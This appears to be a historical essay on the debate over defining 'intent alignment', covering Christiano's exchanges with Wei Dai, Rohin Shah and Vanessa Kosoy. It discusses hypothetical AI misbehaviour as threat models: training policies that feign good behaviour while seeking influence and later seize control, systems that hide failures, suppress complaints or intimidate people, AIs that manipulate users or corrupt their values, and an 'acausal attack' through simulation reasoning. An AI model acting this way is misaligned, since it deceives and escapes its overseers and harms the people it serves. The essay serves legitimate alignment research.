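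Someone in the email discussion also suggested a compromise definition, which described the task as coping with an AI that is not trying to do what people want, either by giving it the right incentives or by limiting the harm it does. Limiting the harm would include boxing, which the 2018 definition excludes. Christiano later said he thought he had misunderstood what Bensinger intended. He had reasoned that if an agent is trying to do what its principal wants, the principal-agent problem is solved. That is a fair description of a solution, but the compromise definition also covered what to do if the problem isn't solved.

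### The argument with Wei Dai

The difference went mostly unnoticed until early April 2018, when Dai published his doubts about whether a system could learn corrigibility safely. In the long discussion that followed, a participant writing as zhukeepa argued that a corrigible AI must be able to tell which decisions are high-impact, or it will not know when to check with its user. Christiano disagreed, arguing that an AI might fail to see that a decision matters morally, and destroy a great deal of value as a result, without being incorrigible. His example was mindcrime on a massive scale, in which the AI simulates minds that suffer.

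Dai asked whether this would at least be a violation of alignment. Christiano replied that he would call it a mistake, or a catastrophic mistake, and would put preventing it under "AI safety". This surprised Dai, because an AI that commits mindcrimes after misunderstanding him seemed to him to be trying to do something he did not want. Christiano agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and explained that he meant it de dicto.

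Dai still could not tell how badly an AI could misjudge its user's values and still count as aligned. Such errors vary in kind and degree, and he thought some must be so severe that nobody would say the AI was trying to do what the user wants. He tentatively suggested scoring an AI by how much of the greatest physically possible value it would achieve with unlimited computing power, so that one that would achieve, say, 80% is 80% aligned.

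Christiano objected that this would measure how well a design solves an unrealistic problem. An AI with unlimited computing power and no equally powerful rivals would avoid most of the difficulties he wanted "alignment" to cover. Its score also wouldn't show how it would behave on real computers with an imperfect understanding of its user. He had no better formal definition, but he thought finding one was a lower priority than making progress on the problem, and would be easier afterwards.

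Dai thought it was "really bad" for such a central term to be unclear. He argued that people who heard that a method could achieve AI alignment might assume it solved much more than Christiano intended, and might make serious policy errors as a result. Dai believed that more people had learned the term from MIRI than from Christiano, so he suggested that Christiano pick a different term or add disclaimers everywhere.

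Christiano replied by recounting the emails. He agreed that Arbital's definition was much broader, but asked whether anyone else used it, and called Dai "the main person I talk to who seems to endorse the very broad reading". Dai found other broad definitions, including one Christiano had written in 2017. Christiano's undated call for research proposals is also broad. It offers funding for work on existential risk from AI that has "irreversible unintended effects on society's trajectory", which a well-meaning AI could also have.

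The two men continued the conversation offline, and Christiano then wrote *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*. In the thread, he gave Dai two examples to illustrate his definition. An AI that fails to notice that mindcrime is a problem is trying to do what its user wants but makes a moral error. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is not aligned, since it keeps the plot secret because it knows its user would object. He admitted that an AI could in principle kill everyone, even secretly, through an honest mistake, and he thought any sensible definition would have to allow for this.

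### Seven mistakes

Bensinger had joined the discussion and defined the alignment problem as finding a way to use AGI for at least some ambitious, high-impact things without inadvertently causing anything terrible, as judged by the operator's own explicit and implicit preferences. Like Christiano, he left out disagreements between people. But he wanted an aligned system to fail gracefully, so that if its developers made a moral error by their own standards, the error would not automatically cause a catastrophe.

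Christiano asked Bensinger whether he agreed with the new post, and which of these seven cases he would count as alignment failures:

1. The AI misses an opportunity for acausal trade, a kind of bargain between agents that cannot communicate but can reason about each other's choices. The opportunity disappears once the AI becomes too powerful.
2. The AI cannot work out a "values handshake" with a competitor, in which both agree to pursue a compromise between their values. It cautiously avoids such agreements and loses to its competitors.
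3. The AI knows how unsure it is about such agreements, but competition is fierce and it takes the risk. It makes a binding agreement that its users eventually recognize as a poor one.
4. The users' values in fact require them to develop as fast as possible. The AI misses this counterintuitive argument, develops too slowly, and loses half the value of the universe.
5. The AI understands consciousness no better than people do. Under competitive pressure it runs simulations that its users would ultimately regard as a catastrophe because of the suffering in them.
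6. The AI has to decide how hard to fight for its users' values, and accepts a risk of extinction that they would find unacceptably high on reflection.
7. Somebody credibly threatens to blow up the world unless the AI hands something over. The AI gives in, although on reflection its users would regard this as a mistake.

Christiano did not count any of them as alignment problems. He argued that people will face them whether or not they build an AI, and that the usual reasons for worrying about alignment have little bearing on how important they are. The techniques for solving them are also probably unrelated to those for building an AI that "won't kill us outright". An AI may well solve many of them, but he expected an AI to prove famous conjectures in computer science too, and nobody calls those alignment problems. He granted that if an AI took control of the world from people and could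 then never resolve these questions, that would probably be a failure of alignment.

In reply, zhukeepa said that he was not Rob but had mentally classified all seven as alignment failures. He expected that, by default, an AI trying to do the right thing would make some mistake of this kind. To be safe, it would have to consult its user before taking any of these actions, and he doubted it would know to do so unless it was already good at working out what is right.

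Christiano thought that the AI could use simple arguments about irreversibility and the use of resources to decide when to ask, in every case except possibly the acausal trade. He accused zhukeepa of imagining an AI that was very smart in some ways and "implausibly dumb in others", worse than even existing machine learning at predicting which situations a person would consider potentially catastrophic. He also expected failures caused by weak abilities to be the easiest kind to study, because researchers can observe them in existing systems.

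Dai did not find such an uneven AI implausible. If either the method of splitting tasks or the machine learning were weak in some area, the finished system would be weak there too. Splitting tasks might also make the system highly capable in some areas long before others.

Christiano's reply is strongest for the binding agreement and the threat, since any reasonably capable AI could see that these are momentous decisions. It is weaker for the AI that develops too slowly. Each delay looks like the cautious choice, so an AI that asks only before drastic steps might never ask. In other cases the AI would ask and get little help, because its users do not understand consciousness either, and a competitor may not wait while they think. This supports both Christiano's claim that these are separate problems, which people would have without AI, and zhukeepa's worry that an AI with good intentions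 could still bring about a catastrophe.

Under Bensinger's definition, probably only some of the seven cases would count as failures. The suffering simulations and the unacceptable risk of extinction look like failures because they are terrible by the users' own standards. The missed trade and the slow development mostly involve lost opportunities, which probably wouldn't count because Bensinger was asking only for an AI that does some ambitious things safely.

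Christiano clearly narrowed the problem on purpose. In 2016, under the name "control", he already described the task as getting systems to try to do the right thing, and in 2018 he gave reasons for leaving the rest out. The clash with MIRI's usage began by accident, because he took the word from a MIRI employee who seemed to be offering it as another name for the problem he was already working on. He also excluded boxing partly by accident, and later said he should have updated the post to allow for it. But by the time he published the definition, Dai had told him that many readers would misunderstand it, and he kept the word anyway. He had no strong view on whether to call this problem "alignment", but he insisted that it needed its own name to separate it from problems like "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy".

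## The debate over the narrowing, 2018 to 2020

In November 2018 the online forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, republished *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* in a series of Christiano's writings on iterated amplification. The post drew more than eighty comments. Wei Dai resumed the argument he had begun in April. Rohin Shah and, about a year later, Vanessa Kosoy debated whether it is useful to separate good intentions from the rest of the problem.

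### Two ways to divide the problem

Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, read the post as a proposal for dividing up the work. Researchers had usually split the goal of building AI systems that do what people want into defining the right behavior and then obtaining it, which Shah called the definition-optimization split. The expected-utility maximizer fits this split well, because its utility function defines what is good and its search through possible actions optimizes for it. An ambitious value learner is one way to get the definition. Shah took Christiano to be proposing a different division, the motivation-competence split, between making an AI try to help and making it able to help.

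Suppose a care home wants an AI to plan its meals. Under the older split, the designers write a function that scores every menu for nutrition, cost and taste, and then build a system that finds the menu with the highest score. Under Shah's split, they first build a system that tries to feed the residents well, and then teach it about nutrition. Suppose also that some residents refuse unfamiliar food, but neither the designers nor the system knows this. The first system serves a high-scoring menu that those residents won't eat, and the score doesn't reflect the problem. The second system notices the uneaten food and tries to find out why.

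Shah preferred the new split mainly because it puts the urgent problem in one half. He thought an AI that is trying to help would still make mistakes but would be much less likely to cause human extinction, although it might do so by building an unaligned successor. Under the older split, either half can lead to catastrophe, because the definition may be wrong or the optimizer may fail in unfamiliar conditions.

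Shah also hoped that a slightly wrong motive would do little harm, for a reason similar to Christiano's basin of attraction. By contrast, a slightly wrong definition can have terrible results when a powerful system pursues it, because a measure becomes a poor guide once people optimize for it (Goodhart's law). Shah admitted that his argument depends a lot on what "slightly worse" means for a motive. Anyone who doubts the basin will also doubt this advantage.

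People also seem to have solved the motivation half of the problem. Shah could easily imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who knew how to work out the best possible behavior for his goals or could carry it out. This is less reassuring about an AI far more capable than the person it serves, because human helpers rarely have such an advantage over the people they help.

His other reasons were more practical. The new split lets the AI talk with people as it works, which is awkward if the definition has to come first. It also applies to fairly weak systems, though not to the weakest. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits is useful, but it makes no sense to ask whether it is trying to help. Finally, researchers had been modeling AI systems as expected-utility maximizers for some time and had produced many negative results and few positive ones.

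Shah also listed drawbacks of the new split. It was informal, whereas the old one came with the mathematics of expected utility. Few people had worked on it, so progress might not be possible. Many researchers would also argue that any sufficiently intelligent system behaves like an expected-utility maximizer, so its makers will face the same problems however they divide the work. Shah was not convinced by this argument and later published an essay against it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called Shah's comment the best concise argument he had read for building something that doesn't look like an expected-utility maximizer.

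### Where motivation ends and competence begins

Dai agreed with most of Shah's points, but in a later comment he doubted that the problems of motivation and competence can be solved separately. A team that has specified a good utility function can plug it into better and better optimizers, but Dai saw no similar way to plug in a good motive. Suppose researchers build a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help *H*. It would have a good motive but would be only as capable as a person, and the design would include no method for making it more capable while keeping the motive.

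In Dai's example, the imitation has access to a superintelligent oracle, a system that only answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks questions that lead the oracle to pursue harmful ends of its own, and the world is destroyed. Dai asked whether this was a failure of motivation or of competence.

Shah first called it a failure of competence, because the imitation didn't want to destroy the world and didn't foresee that it would. Dai pointed out that once the oracle began to pursue harmful ends, the combined system was no longer trying to do what *H* wanted. Shah replied that he had meant only the imitation. He would not apply the split to the combined system, which contained several agents and had no single motive.

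But iterated amplification also involves many agents. With unlimited computation and training data, it should approach an ideal Christiano called HCH, an endless tree of people who can each pass subquestions to others below them. If the split does not apply to systems like this, it does not apply to the scheme Christiano needed his definition for.

Christiano thought "trying" applies to a group as well as to a single agent, as long as the group is coherent enough to have one aim. In his view, the oracle is not aligned when someone asks it a dangerous question, and the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask one. For systems that may have several aims at once, he suggested a stricter test, that *H* must want all of *A*'s aims. He was not satisfied with this version either.

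Dai replied that alignment then seems to be a property of a system in a particular situation, rather than of the system alone. He asked when anyone could call an AI aligned, or the problem solved. One possible standard was that people could reasonably expect to keep the AI out of situations where its alignment fails. This would be much more demanding than requiring a good motive, because someone has to know which situations those are.

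Shah came to agree with Christiano, and suggested that HCH might be one of the few coherent multi-agent systems. Dai gave a counterexample in which the person at the top of the tree, not understanding corrigibility well enough, asks for a good approximation of the user's utility function and then asks which action would maximize it. The tree would then be maximizing an approximate utility function, which the scheme was supposed to avoid, even though everyone in it meant well.

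Shah conceded that researchers could not define a motive precisely enough to work on competence independently. He hoped to solve motivation first, which he thought would deal with most of the danger, and leave competence for later. Christiano added that the older split handled systems of many agents no better, and that the AI systems people were likely to build would probably not fit it. That prediction has held so far, since developers do not write down a utility function for a language model to maximize, although they still have to choose what to reward in training.

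### Value corruption

Dai objected mainly that the new split moved several problems he considered urgent out of "alignment" and into "competence", which implied that they mattered less. These included helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. He was especially worried about value corruption, in which human values change for the worse under the influence of AI, including well-meaning AI.

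Dai based this worry on a known weakness of machine learning. An image classifier may work well on pictures like those in its training data but fail on unusual ones. People can also fool it with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to cause mistakes. He saw no reason to expect human judgments about value to be any more robust. People developed these judgments in a limited range of circumstances, and an AI that was trying to help could take people far outside that range.

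An AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up. It might offer them pleasures they cannot resist, like much stronger versions of video games and social media. If it searches for ways to make the world better for them, it may find plans that appeal to them only because of flaws in their judgment. And if they ask it for moral guidance, it may come up with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

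For example, a woman asks her AI how to be a better person. It sincerely looks for the most convincing moral argument, and the one it finds persuades her that strangers don't matter. She thanks the AI and asks it to help her live by her new values. The AI has been trying to do what she wants throughout, so under Christiano's definition it is aligned, and what happened to her was a mistake.

Shah thought that a well-motivated AI would easily realize that it should help people understand their values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. He was less optimistic about defending people against manipulation, which requires a lot of skill and cannot wait until the AI has acquired that skill.

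Dai agreed that the AI would realize it should help, but thought that helping would be much harder. He also asked how it could tell which actions are irreversible. The answer depends on people's values, because an action is irreversible in the relevant sense if they cannot undo its effect on what they value. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might think that he ought to spend everything he has on preventing the colonization of space, and that almost any other use of his time is an irreversible loss. An AI that has very little idea what its user values might find no action that is safe under all the values the user could have.

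Alex Turner, who was developing a way to measure an AI's impact, thought this was too pessimistic. He proposed penalizing an AI for changing how well it could achieve various goals, and he had unpublished experiments in which this worked even when the goals were random. The method would not require the AI to know people's true values. Shah also had a modest aim, which was for an AI to get approval before doing anything a person would find crazy, just as most employees know which decisions to take to their manager.

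But Dai thought asking was part of the danger. He compared a human being to a badly designed AI, full of tangled code and security holes, that has passed safety tests only on a very narrow range of inputs. In his view, a powerful AI should not show a person just any plan it is considering. It would have to break the decision into small questions the person can handle safely, then infer what they would say about the whole. If it does this badly, it may corrupt the person by asking.

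This is a strong reply to the idea Christiano relied on in April, that an AI can avoid the worst mistakes by consulting its user. Shah answered that the AI could take on new kinds of action gradually, while people give cautious answers and think for a long time about anything with a large impact. That would reduce the risk in each question but slow the AI down. When Dai pointed out that cautious AIs would be at a disadvantage against less cautious ones, Shah accepted that this made the problem harder.

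### The numbers

Christiano agreed that value corruption was a real problem. He thought alignment was more urgent, but said that this was an entirely quantitative judgment and that he knew of no simple argument for it. He put the chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 subjective years at more than one in three. (Subjective years measure time roughly by how much happens in it, so a period in which AI speeds everything up counts as longer.) In that case, he expected alignment failures to destroy perhaps 20% of the total value of the future. The expected loss is then

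$$\frac{1}{3} \times 20\% \approx 6.7\%, \qquad \frac{6.7\%}{20 \text{ years}} \approx 0.33\% \text{ per year}$$

Christiano rounded this to 0.3% a year. He guessed that trying to influence how society's values change would be about a tenth as cost-effective as working on alignment.

Dai took this to mean that Christiano expected value corruption to destroy only 2% of the future's value, a tenth of 20%. Christiano explained that the factor of ten originally referred to cost-effectiveness. Even if two problems threaten the same amount of value, working on one is ten times less cost-effective if a year of research reduces that problem by a tenth as much.

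Dai thought the danger of a well-motivated AI corrupting human values was comparable to that of a badly motivated AI. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from each above 20%, given superhuman AI within 20 subjective years. Christiano had estimated the share of the future's value that would be lost, but the two measures are similar if such a catastrophe destroys nearly all of that value. On Dai's figures, value corruption alone reduces the future's expected value by at least another 0.33% a year.

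By his count, about 20 researchers also worked full-time on AI motivation, while nobody worked on value corruption. He suggested a rule of thumb that a risk *X* times as large should have about *X* times as many people working on it. By that rule, value corruption should have at least two people working on it even if the risk were ten times smaller.

Christiano thought this was roughly right, though he might give a more tractable risk two to ten times as many resources relative to its size. He was happy with the recommendation of about ten people on motivation for each person on value drift, his name for the problem. With 20 people on motivation, that also means two on value drift. They disagreed greatly about the size of the risk but agreed that someone should work on it. Christiano said he would be happy to fund such work.

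Dai did not justify his 20% in detail and said he was not sure how to argue the point with Christiano, so Christiano sketched an argument for him. Human values might be so sensitive to people's surroundings that one generation's changes could halve the value of the future. There might also be a 50% chance that AI speeds up such changes far more than it speeds up understanding of how to prevent them. Several other things would also have to be true, including that better understanding would make much difference and that researchers could realistically achieve it.

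The product of the two figures in this sketch is 25%, more than the 20% that Christiano expected from alignment failures. He offered the figures only as part of a possible argument, but they show how much his ranking depended on the remaining steps.

He doubted those steps for two main reasons. One was that people who care about the problem already have a reasonable idea of how to avoid it, once their AI is aligned. They can keep their own moral development apart from economic and military competition, and let AI systems do the competing. In an extreme version, a person lives in isolation, reflects at their own pace, and takes control of their resources when they feel ready.

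Christiano also thought that most people do not care how their values change, so knowing how to prevent such changes may not help much. Dai drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if users don't care, the designers of AI systems have more influence over what happens to users' values, and that a small number of designers is easier to convince than everyone who uses their products. Christiano agreed that trying to influence such changes was reasonable, but noted that some of this would be a zero-sum struggle.

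None of these estimates were based on data, and the discussion did not bring them closer together. But it did change how Christiano defended his definition. He wrote that it was "bad to use a definitional move" to set research priorities implicitly, and that he should not have given the lower urgency of the excluded problems as a reason for leaving them out. He still wanted to separate those problems from alignment so that people could compare their importance and work on them independently.

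Later in the discussion he promised to soften the post, but then decided it basically reflected what he meant. He explained that the narrow definition covered only one of the high-priority problems. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* still says that the broader definition includes many problems he considers "much less urgent".

### Technical and social solutions

Shah also qualified his claim that motivation was the urgent part, saying he had not been thinking about problems like Dai's, which he classed as "strategy". He suspected that Dai was talking about how to make the future go well, while he himself was talking about how to get AIs to do what people want.

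He expected the solutions to Dai's problems to be mainly social. If an AI's operators agree that they have hard philosophical questions to settle before making any irrevocable decisions, a well-motivated AI will help them. If they do not agree, he could not see how to build an AI that would help with these questions anyway, or why anyone would want to use it. He therefore thought the task was to convince people, for instance by writing about what humanity should do after AGI arrives.

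Dai was not reassured, because an AI aligned with Alice would help her manipulate Bob if she wanted to. He also thought that coordination between people would probably fail. If Shah was right that it would succeed, Dai argued, people could also coordinate to delay AI and give researchers as much time as they needed to solve the motivation problem.

Shah replied that AI development was already under way, whereas there were few established norms about how to use advanced AI, so nobody would have to overturn them. Shah also argued that people more easily accept restrictions on something they don't have yet, especially if they expect to get something else soon. For example, someone about to get a hovercar may not mind waiting longer for a trip to Mars. Dai asked whether the same argument would have seemed just as good before AI development began, when a ban would also have restricted something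 nobody had yet. Shah's reasoning does seem to imply that people would have agreed to such a ban, but they did not.

Dai also gave examples of technical work that could help. Researchers could try to build an AI that is at least as good at philosophy as it is at technology. Its user could then ask whether a new technology was likely to corrupt her, or whether an argument that moved her was a good one. Or researchers could work out what makes moral claims true and use this to design an AI that learns its user's real values. If the user became corrupted, the AI would still know those values and might later be able to restore them.

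Christiano agreed with part of this. He thought that making AI systems relatively better at philosophical questions was one of the most promising ways to reduce value drift, and that research on splitting hard questions into easier ones could help with this. So value corruption is not only a social problem, although most of Christiano's and Shah's remarks suggested that the social part was larger.

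### What "wants" refers to

A further disagreement about value corruption was partly a misunderstanding. Christiano preferred to say that society's values will change and that people have preferences about how they change. Dai objected that this seemed to assume that there are no moral truths. Mathematicians want their beliefs to be true, so they would not describe mathematics as a matter of how they would like their beliefs to change. If there are moral truths, people can also be wrong about how they want their values to develop, and an AI might need to warn them.

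Christiano saw no difference here that would affect the design of an AI. He argued that people can be mistaken about their own preferences even if there are no moral truths, because those preferences may depend on facts they don't know. He had used "what *H* wants" to mean an idealized version of *H*'s wishes, though he found that version hard to define. He thought saying "truly wants" only added emphasis.

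Dai had mostly taken the word to mean what a person currently thinks she wants, and he warned that other readers would do the same. Under Christiano's explanation, the woman who no longer cares about strangers has not got what she wants, whatever she tells her AI. Value corruption is therefore a failure to give her what she wants, but it does not make the AI unaligned, because the AI was trying to do what she wants. Another participant asked how Christiano would define the idealization, but nobody in the discussion gave an answer.

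Dai and Christiano came closer to agreement on terminology. Dai suggested keeping "AI alignment" for the broad field and calling Christiano's problem "AI motivation". Christiano objected that most people already used "alignment" for something close to the narrow problem, and that "motivation" made AI systems sound too human. He proposed "beneficial AI" for the broad field instead. Dai thought this was the best choice if everyone could agree to switch, but people did not agree.

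### Kosoy's review

About a year later, LessWrong held a review of posts published in 2018, in which users nominated posts, critically assessed them and voted. One user nominated *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* mainly because of Shah's comment. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, reviewed the post and argued against Shah's split. She thought intent alignment was too ill-defined and, insofar as it was well-defined, too weak to address the urgent core of the problem.

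She illustrated the vagueness with inverse reinforcement learning, the method Russell had proposed for learning human values. A system that uses this method has to assume something about how people's behavior relates to what they want. If it assumes people are good at getting what they want, and it observes a commuter who always misjudges the walk to the station and arrives twenty minutes early, it will infer that she likes waiting on the platform. A powerful enough system might then delay her trains so that she waits longer.

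Kosoy asked whether a system like this is intent aligned. It is trying to do what the commuter wants but is wrong about what that is. If its assumptions are bad enough, it may infer a goal unrelated to the commuter's wishes. Kosoy asked where the boundary lies between being wrong about what the user wants and optimizing something completely unrelated.

Christiano's test, from his example of apples and oranges, is whether the AI's aim depends on what *H* wants. This test does not settle the commuter's case. The system's aim depends on her, because the system would infer a different goal if she behaved differently, but it interprets everything she does through the same false assumption. If she starts leaving home later to avoid the wait, it may conclude that her tastes have changed and never learn that she disliked waiting. An observer could describe the system as a helper that misunderstands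 her or as a machine with a goal of its own. Kosoy objected that intent alignment depends on how people interpret an algorithm, and not only on the algorithm.

She illustrated the weakness with a stranger example, which she called an acausal attack. An AI called Alpha is trying to help its user. It considers many hypotheses about the world, and one of them is that it is inside a simulation controlled by another agent, Beta. In this hypothesis, the simulation looks exactly like the real Earth until a moment of Beta's choosing. Alpha compares the two possibilities by Bayes' rule:

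$$\frac{P(\text{simulation} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{Earth} \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{simulation})}{P(\text{Earth})} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{simulation})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{Earth})}$$

As long as the simulation would look exactly like Earth, the last fraction equals 1, and nothing Alpha observes can change its mind. If it started out thinking the simulation nine times as likely as the real Earth, it still thinks so years later. It may then take an irreversible action that would be good for its user in Beta's simulation. If Alpha is really on Earth, the action is a disaster for the user and may be just what Beta wanted. The attack requires no contact between Beta and Alpha, because it works through Alpha's own reasoning about what Beta might do.

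Shah accepted that a well-meaning AI could in theory make such a sophisticated and catastrophic mistake, but he would find it very surprising, especially if its designers had trained it to be corrigible. If Alpha acted even though it could predict that its user would tell it not to, it would not be corrigible and could hardly count as intent aligned.

Kosoy replied that Alpha might wrongly predict that the user would approve, because the user in Beta's simulation would. The real user might also approve if the same false hypothesis had disabled Alpha's safeguards against manipulating people. And if Shah needed corrigibility to rule out such cases, he seemed to be conceding that intent alignment was not enough.

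Shah agreed that the example showed how flawed reasoning could systematically lead to catastrophe, but he saw no argument that this was likely. The first AGIs might not think about simulations at all, or it might be impossible to construct such a convincing hypothesis. He thought it more likely that an AGI would pursue something other than what people want. Kosoy answered that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if it is large enough and takes a long time to address.

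Shah imagined Kosoy arguing that intent alignment might reduce the risk from 10% to 3%, while her own research could reduce it from 10% to 1%. He replied that researchers could deal with the rest once they had worked out intent alignment. With these made-up numbers, intent alignment achieves seven of the nine percentage points of risk reduction, which is a good reason to start with it if the remaining work can wait. But Kosoy, like Dai, doubted that motives and reasoning can be separated. If an AI's intentions depend on how it reasons about its world and its user, researchers cannot finish work on its intentions before they start work on its reasoning.

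### Assistance games

Shah contributed a late review of his own. He still agreed with his original comment and had since found another argument for intent alignment. He thought intent alignment looked like a generalization of assistance games. These are a family of mathematical models that developed from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Russell's game between a human and a robot that does not know the human's values.

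Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the human's reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function she might have, and updates these probabilities as it watches her act. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

For instance, a household robot finds a jar of gray paste in the refrigerator. It thinks there is an 80% chance that this is spoiled food and a 20% chance that it is a sourdough starter its owner wants to keep. Throwing away spoiled food is worth 1 point, throwing away the starter costs 10, and leaving the jar alone is worth nothing. The expected reward for throwing it away now is

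$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1.2$$

so the robot leaves it. But it can also wait for a week and watch. Suppose that an owner who wants to keep a starter has a 90% chance of feeding it during the week, and that nobody feeds spoiled food. If the week passes and she has not touched the jar, the probability that she wants it falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 2.4\%$$

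Throwing the jar away is now worth about +0.73, so the robot does it. Before the week began, there was an 82% chance of this outcome, so the plan to wait was worth 0.82 × 0.73, or about 0.6 points. That is better than throwing the jar out at once or leaving it there forever. The robot waits and watches because it wants its owner to get a high reward and does not know what she wants, not because anyone programmed it to be careful or curious.

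Shah expected an intent-aligned AI to behave like this for the same reason, since an AI that is trying to help someone has a reason to form beliefs about what she cares about and to gather information that improves them. He hoped that researchers could get the good behavior of assistance games this way without their assumptions, such as that the human has a fixed reward function and knows it. Dai's worry about value corruption is largely that this assumption is false.

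This partly answers the complaint that intent alignment is too vague, because it gives a precise case of a machine trying to help a person it does not fully understand. But the robot's good behavior depends on the assumptions in the model. If its owner is away for the week, she will not feed the starter, and a robot that hasn't allowed for this will confidently throw it out. The system that delays the commuter's trains makes the same kind of error. An AI without these built-in assumptions would still need some way to interpret what people do, and Shah hoped that wanting to help would lead it to a good one.

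## The label and the maps, 2019 to 2021

Other researchers quoted Christiano's definition before it had its own name. Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, found no single accepted definition of "AI alignment", but wrote that Christiano's had "gained a decent amount of traction". The definition could, if taken literally, cover the whole field of AI, because every AI system is supposed to do what somebody wants. Carroll explained that "AI alignment", in its original context, referred mainly to highly capable systems, not to a robot that sorts objects on an assembly line.

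Carroll quoted the definition in a December 2018 survey but hardly used it. The rest of the survey is about "value alignment". It compares methods within the expected-utility framework and concentrates on how each one specifies the right behavior. Carroll thought specifying the right behavior for every task looked impossibly hard, since it would mean describing human values completely, weighing one person's values against another's, and allowing for changes over time. Christiano had chosen his definition partly to avoid having to do this.

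### A name for the definition

The name followed within a few months. In *What failure looks like*, posted on 17 March 2019, Christiano (2019) described what he considered "the most important problems if we fail to solve intent alignment". This is the earliest firmly dated use of the label found so far, but it may not be the first, since Christiano did not explain the term.

"Intent alignment" means that the AI itself intends to do the right thing, which for Christiano is whatever *H* wants. Some readers mistakenly took the phrase to mean that the AI matches what people intend. The longer name also left the word "alignment" free for a broader meaning, as Dai had wanted.

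### Two stories of failure

The post describes AI failure in two stories. Christiano thought failure would probably look different from the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which one malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

The first is about goals that are easy to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so persuasion improves faster than this sort of help.

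People therefore give their AI systems measurable substitutes for what they care about. A police force might use the number of complaints and how safe people say they feel. At first these figures improve because the streets are safer, but eventually they improve because the system hides its failures, suppresses complaints and intimidates people. Officials notice some of this and choose better measures, but as society becomes more complex they need AI to find the faults too, and that AI is also pursuing a measurable substitute.

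In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is going. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

The second story is about what training might produce by accident. Training tries out a vast number of policies and keeps the ones that score well. In a later comment, Christiano imagined a policy whose goal is to have paperclips in the very long run. If it understands its situation, it can work out that scoring well now is the way to get paperclips later, so it scores well and training may keep it. A policy whose goal is simply to do its job also scores well, so developers cannot tell from the score alone which one they have.

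Christiano did not know how often training would produce policies that seek influence. Many different goals give a policy a reason to do so, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, and it might produce one that has roughly the intended goal before any policy is capable enough to pretend to have it. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

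In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a bang", such systems make themselves useful for as long as people could recover from a failure. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster makes several automated systems fail together, and the remaining systems have more to gain from seizing control than from cooperating.

The second story is clearly about a failure of intent alignment, because the policy was never trying to do what its operator wanted. The first is more mixed. In one of its examples, an investor wants his money to change the world, and his advisers manipulate him into thinking that it has. Those advisers are not trying to do what he wants. In another, a corporation profits by extortion. If its owners want profit by any means, software that extorts money for them is doing what they want, and the harm falls on other people.

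Dai replied with several disasters that the stories left out or did not make obvious, such as AI propaganda that drives everyone "effectively insane" and AI systems that lock in a bad version of human values. Christiano classed both as problems separate from intent alignment. This puzzled Dai, who saw propaganda as an extreme case of getting what you can measure. But the definition does separate the two cases, because an AI that deceives the public may be doing what the propagandist using it wants, whereas an AI that deceives its own user is not doing what that user wants. Dai also worried that one vivid story would lead readers to think it described the only risk, or the main one.

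The researcher Carl Shulman complained that the post hid how the stories end. A Vox article had described the first story as one of human irrelevance, with no robot armies taking control. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the ending, and said he had meant "influence" to include control of the military. But he thought developers could probably specify goals well enough to keep AI systems from killing people, at least for a long time. He thought the danger of an AI killing everyone came from the kind of failure in the second story. He also thought people would probably solve intent alignment well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

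### Christiano's map

In a talk called *Current work in AI alignment*, which other researchers were drawing on by 2020, Christiano drew a tree that placed intent alignment under the goal "make AI go well", beside two other tasks, making AI competent and coping with its impacts. Competence includes everything that helps a well-meaning system succeed. Coping with impacts is largely a matter of policy and institutions, and would include failures among many people and many AI systems. Christiano described intent alignment as perhaps the minimum anyone would want from an AI, that "at least it is trying".

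The next division depends on what Christiano called the alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance that comes from building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Suppose a hospital can train a medical assistant for $10 million by rewarding answers that patients like, or for $13 million by a method that makes it try to help them. The tax is $3 million, or 30%. If the second method costs the same as the first but makes the assistant's diagnoses less accurate, the tax is the loss in accuracy.

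People can pay the tax or reduce it. Paying it means persuading developers and governments to care enough, or negotiating agreements so that those who pay do not lose to those who don't. Reducing it is a technical problem, and a low tax would also give developers less reason to break any agreement they made.

Researchers can reduce the tax by making easily aligned algorithms more competitive or by finding out how to align the algorithms that developers already use. An algorithm might be easy to align because people can follow how it reaches decisions. Christiano considered algorithms for planning, deduction and learning separately. A planner goes wrong if it judges plans by a standard that people don't share. Deduction looks safer, since valid reasoning adds nothing to its premises, but a system that reasons flawlessly from badly chosen axioms can still recommend terrible actions.

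For learning algorithms, the problem splits again, into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means the training objective matches what people want, and inner alignment means the trained model pursues that objective. Christiano mentioned three kinds of technique for inner alignment: training on inputs chosen to make the model fail, looking inside the model, and proving things about its behavior.

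Outer alignment is easier when a teacher understands the task. A model can imitate what the teacher does, learn from the teacher's feedback, or infer what the teacher is trying to achieve. Feedback and inference usually need less of the teacher's time than imitation. Going beyond any human teacher is the hard part. To do so, a model might extrapolate well from what it has learned or infer people's real preferences despite their mistakes. Christiano spent most of his effort on building a better teacher.

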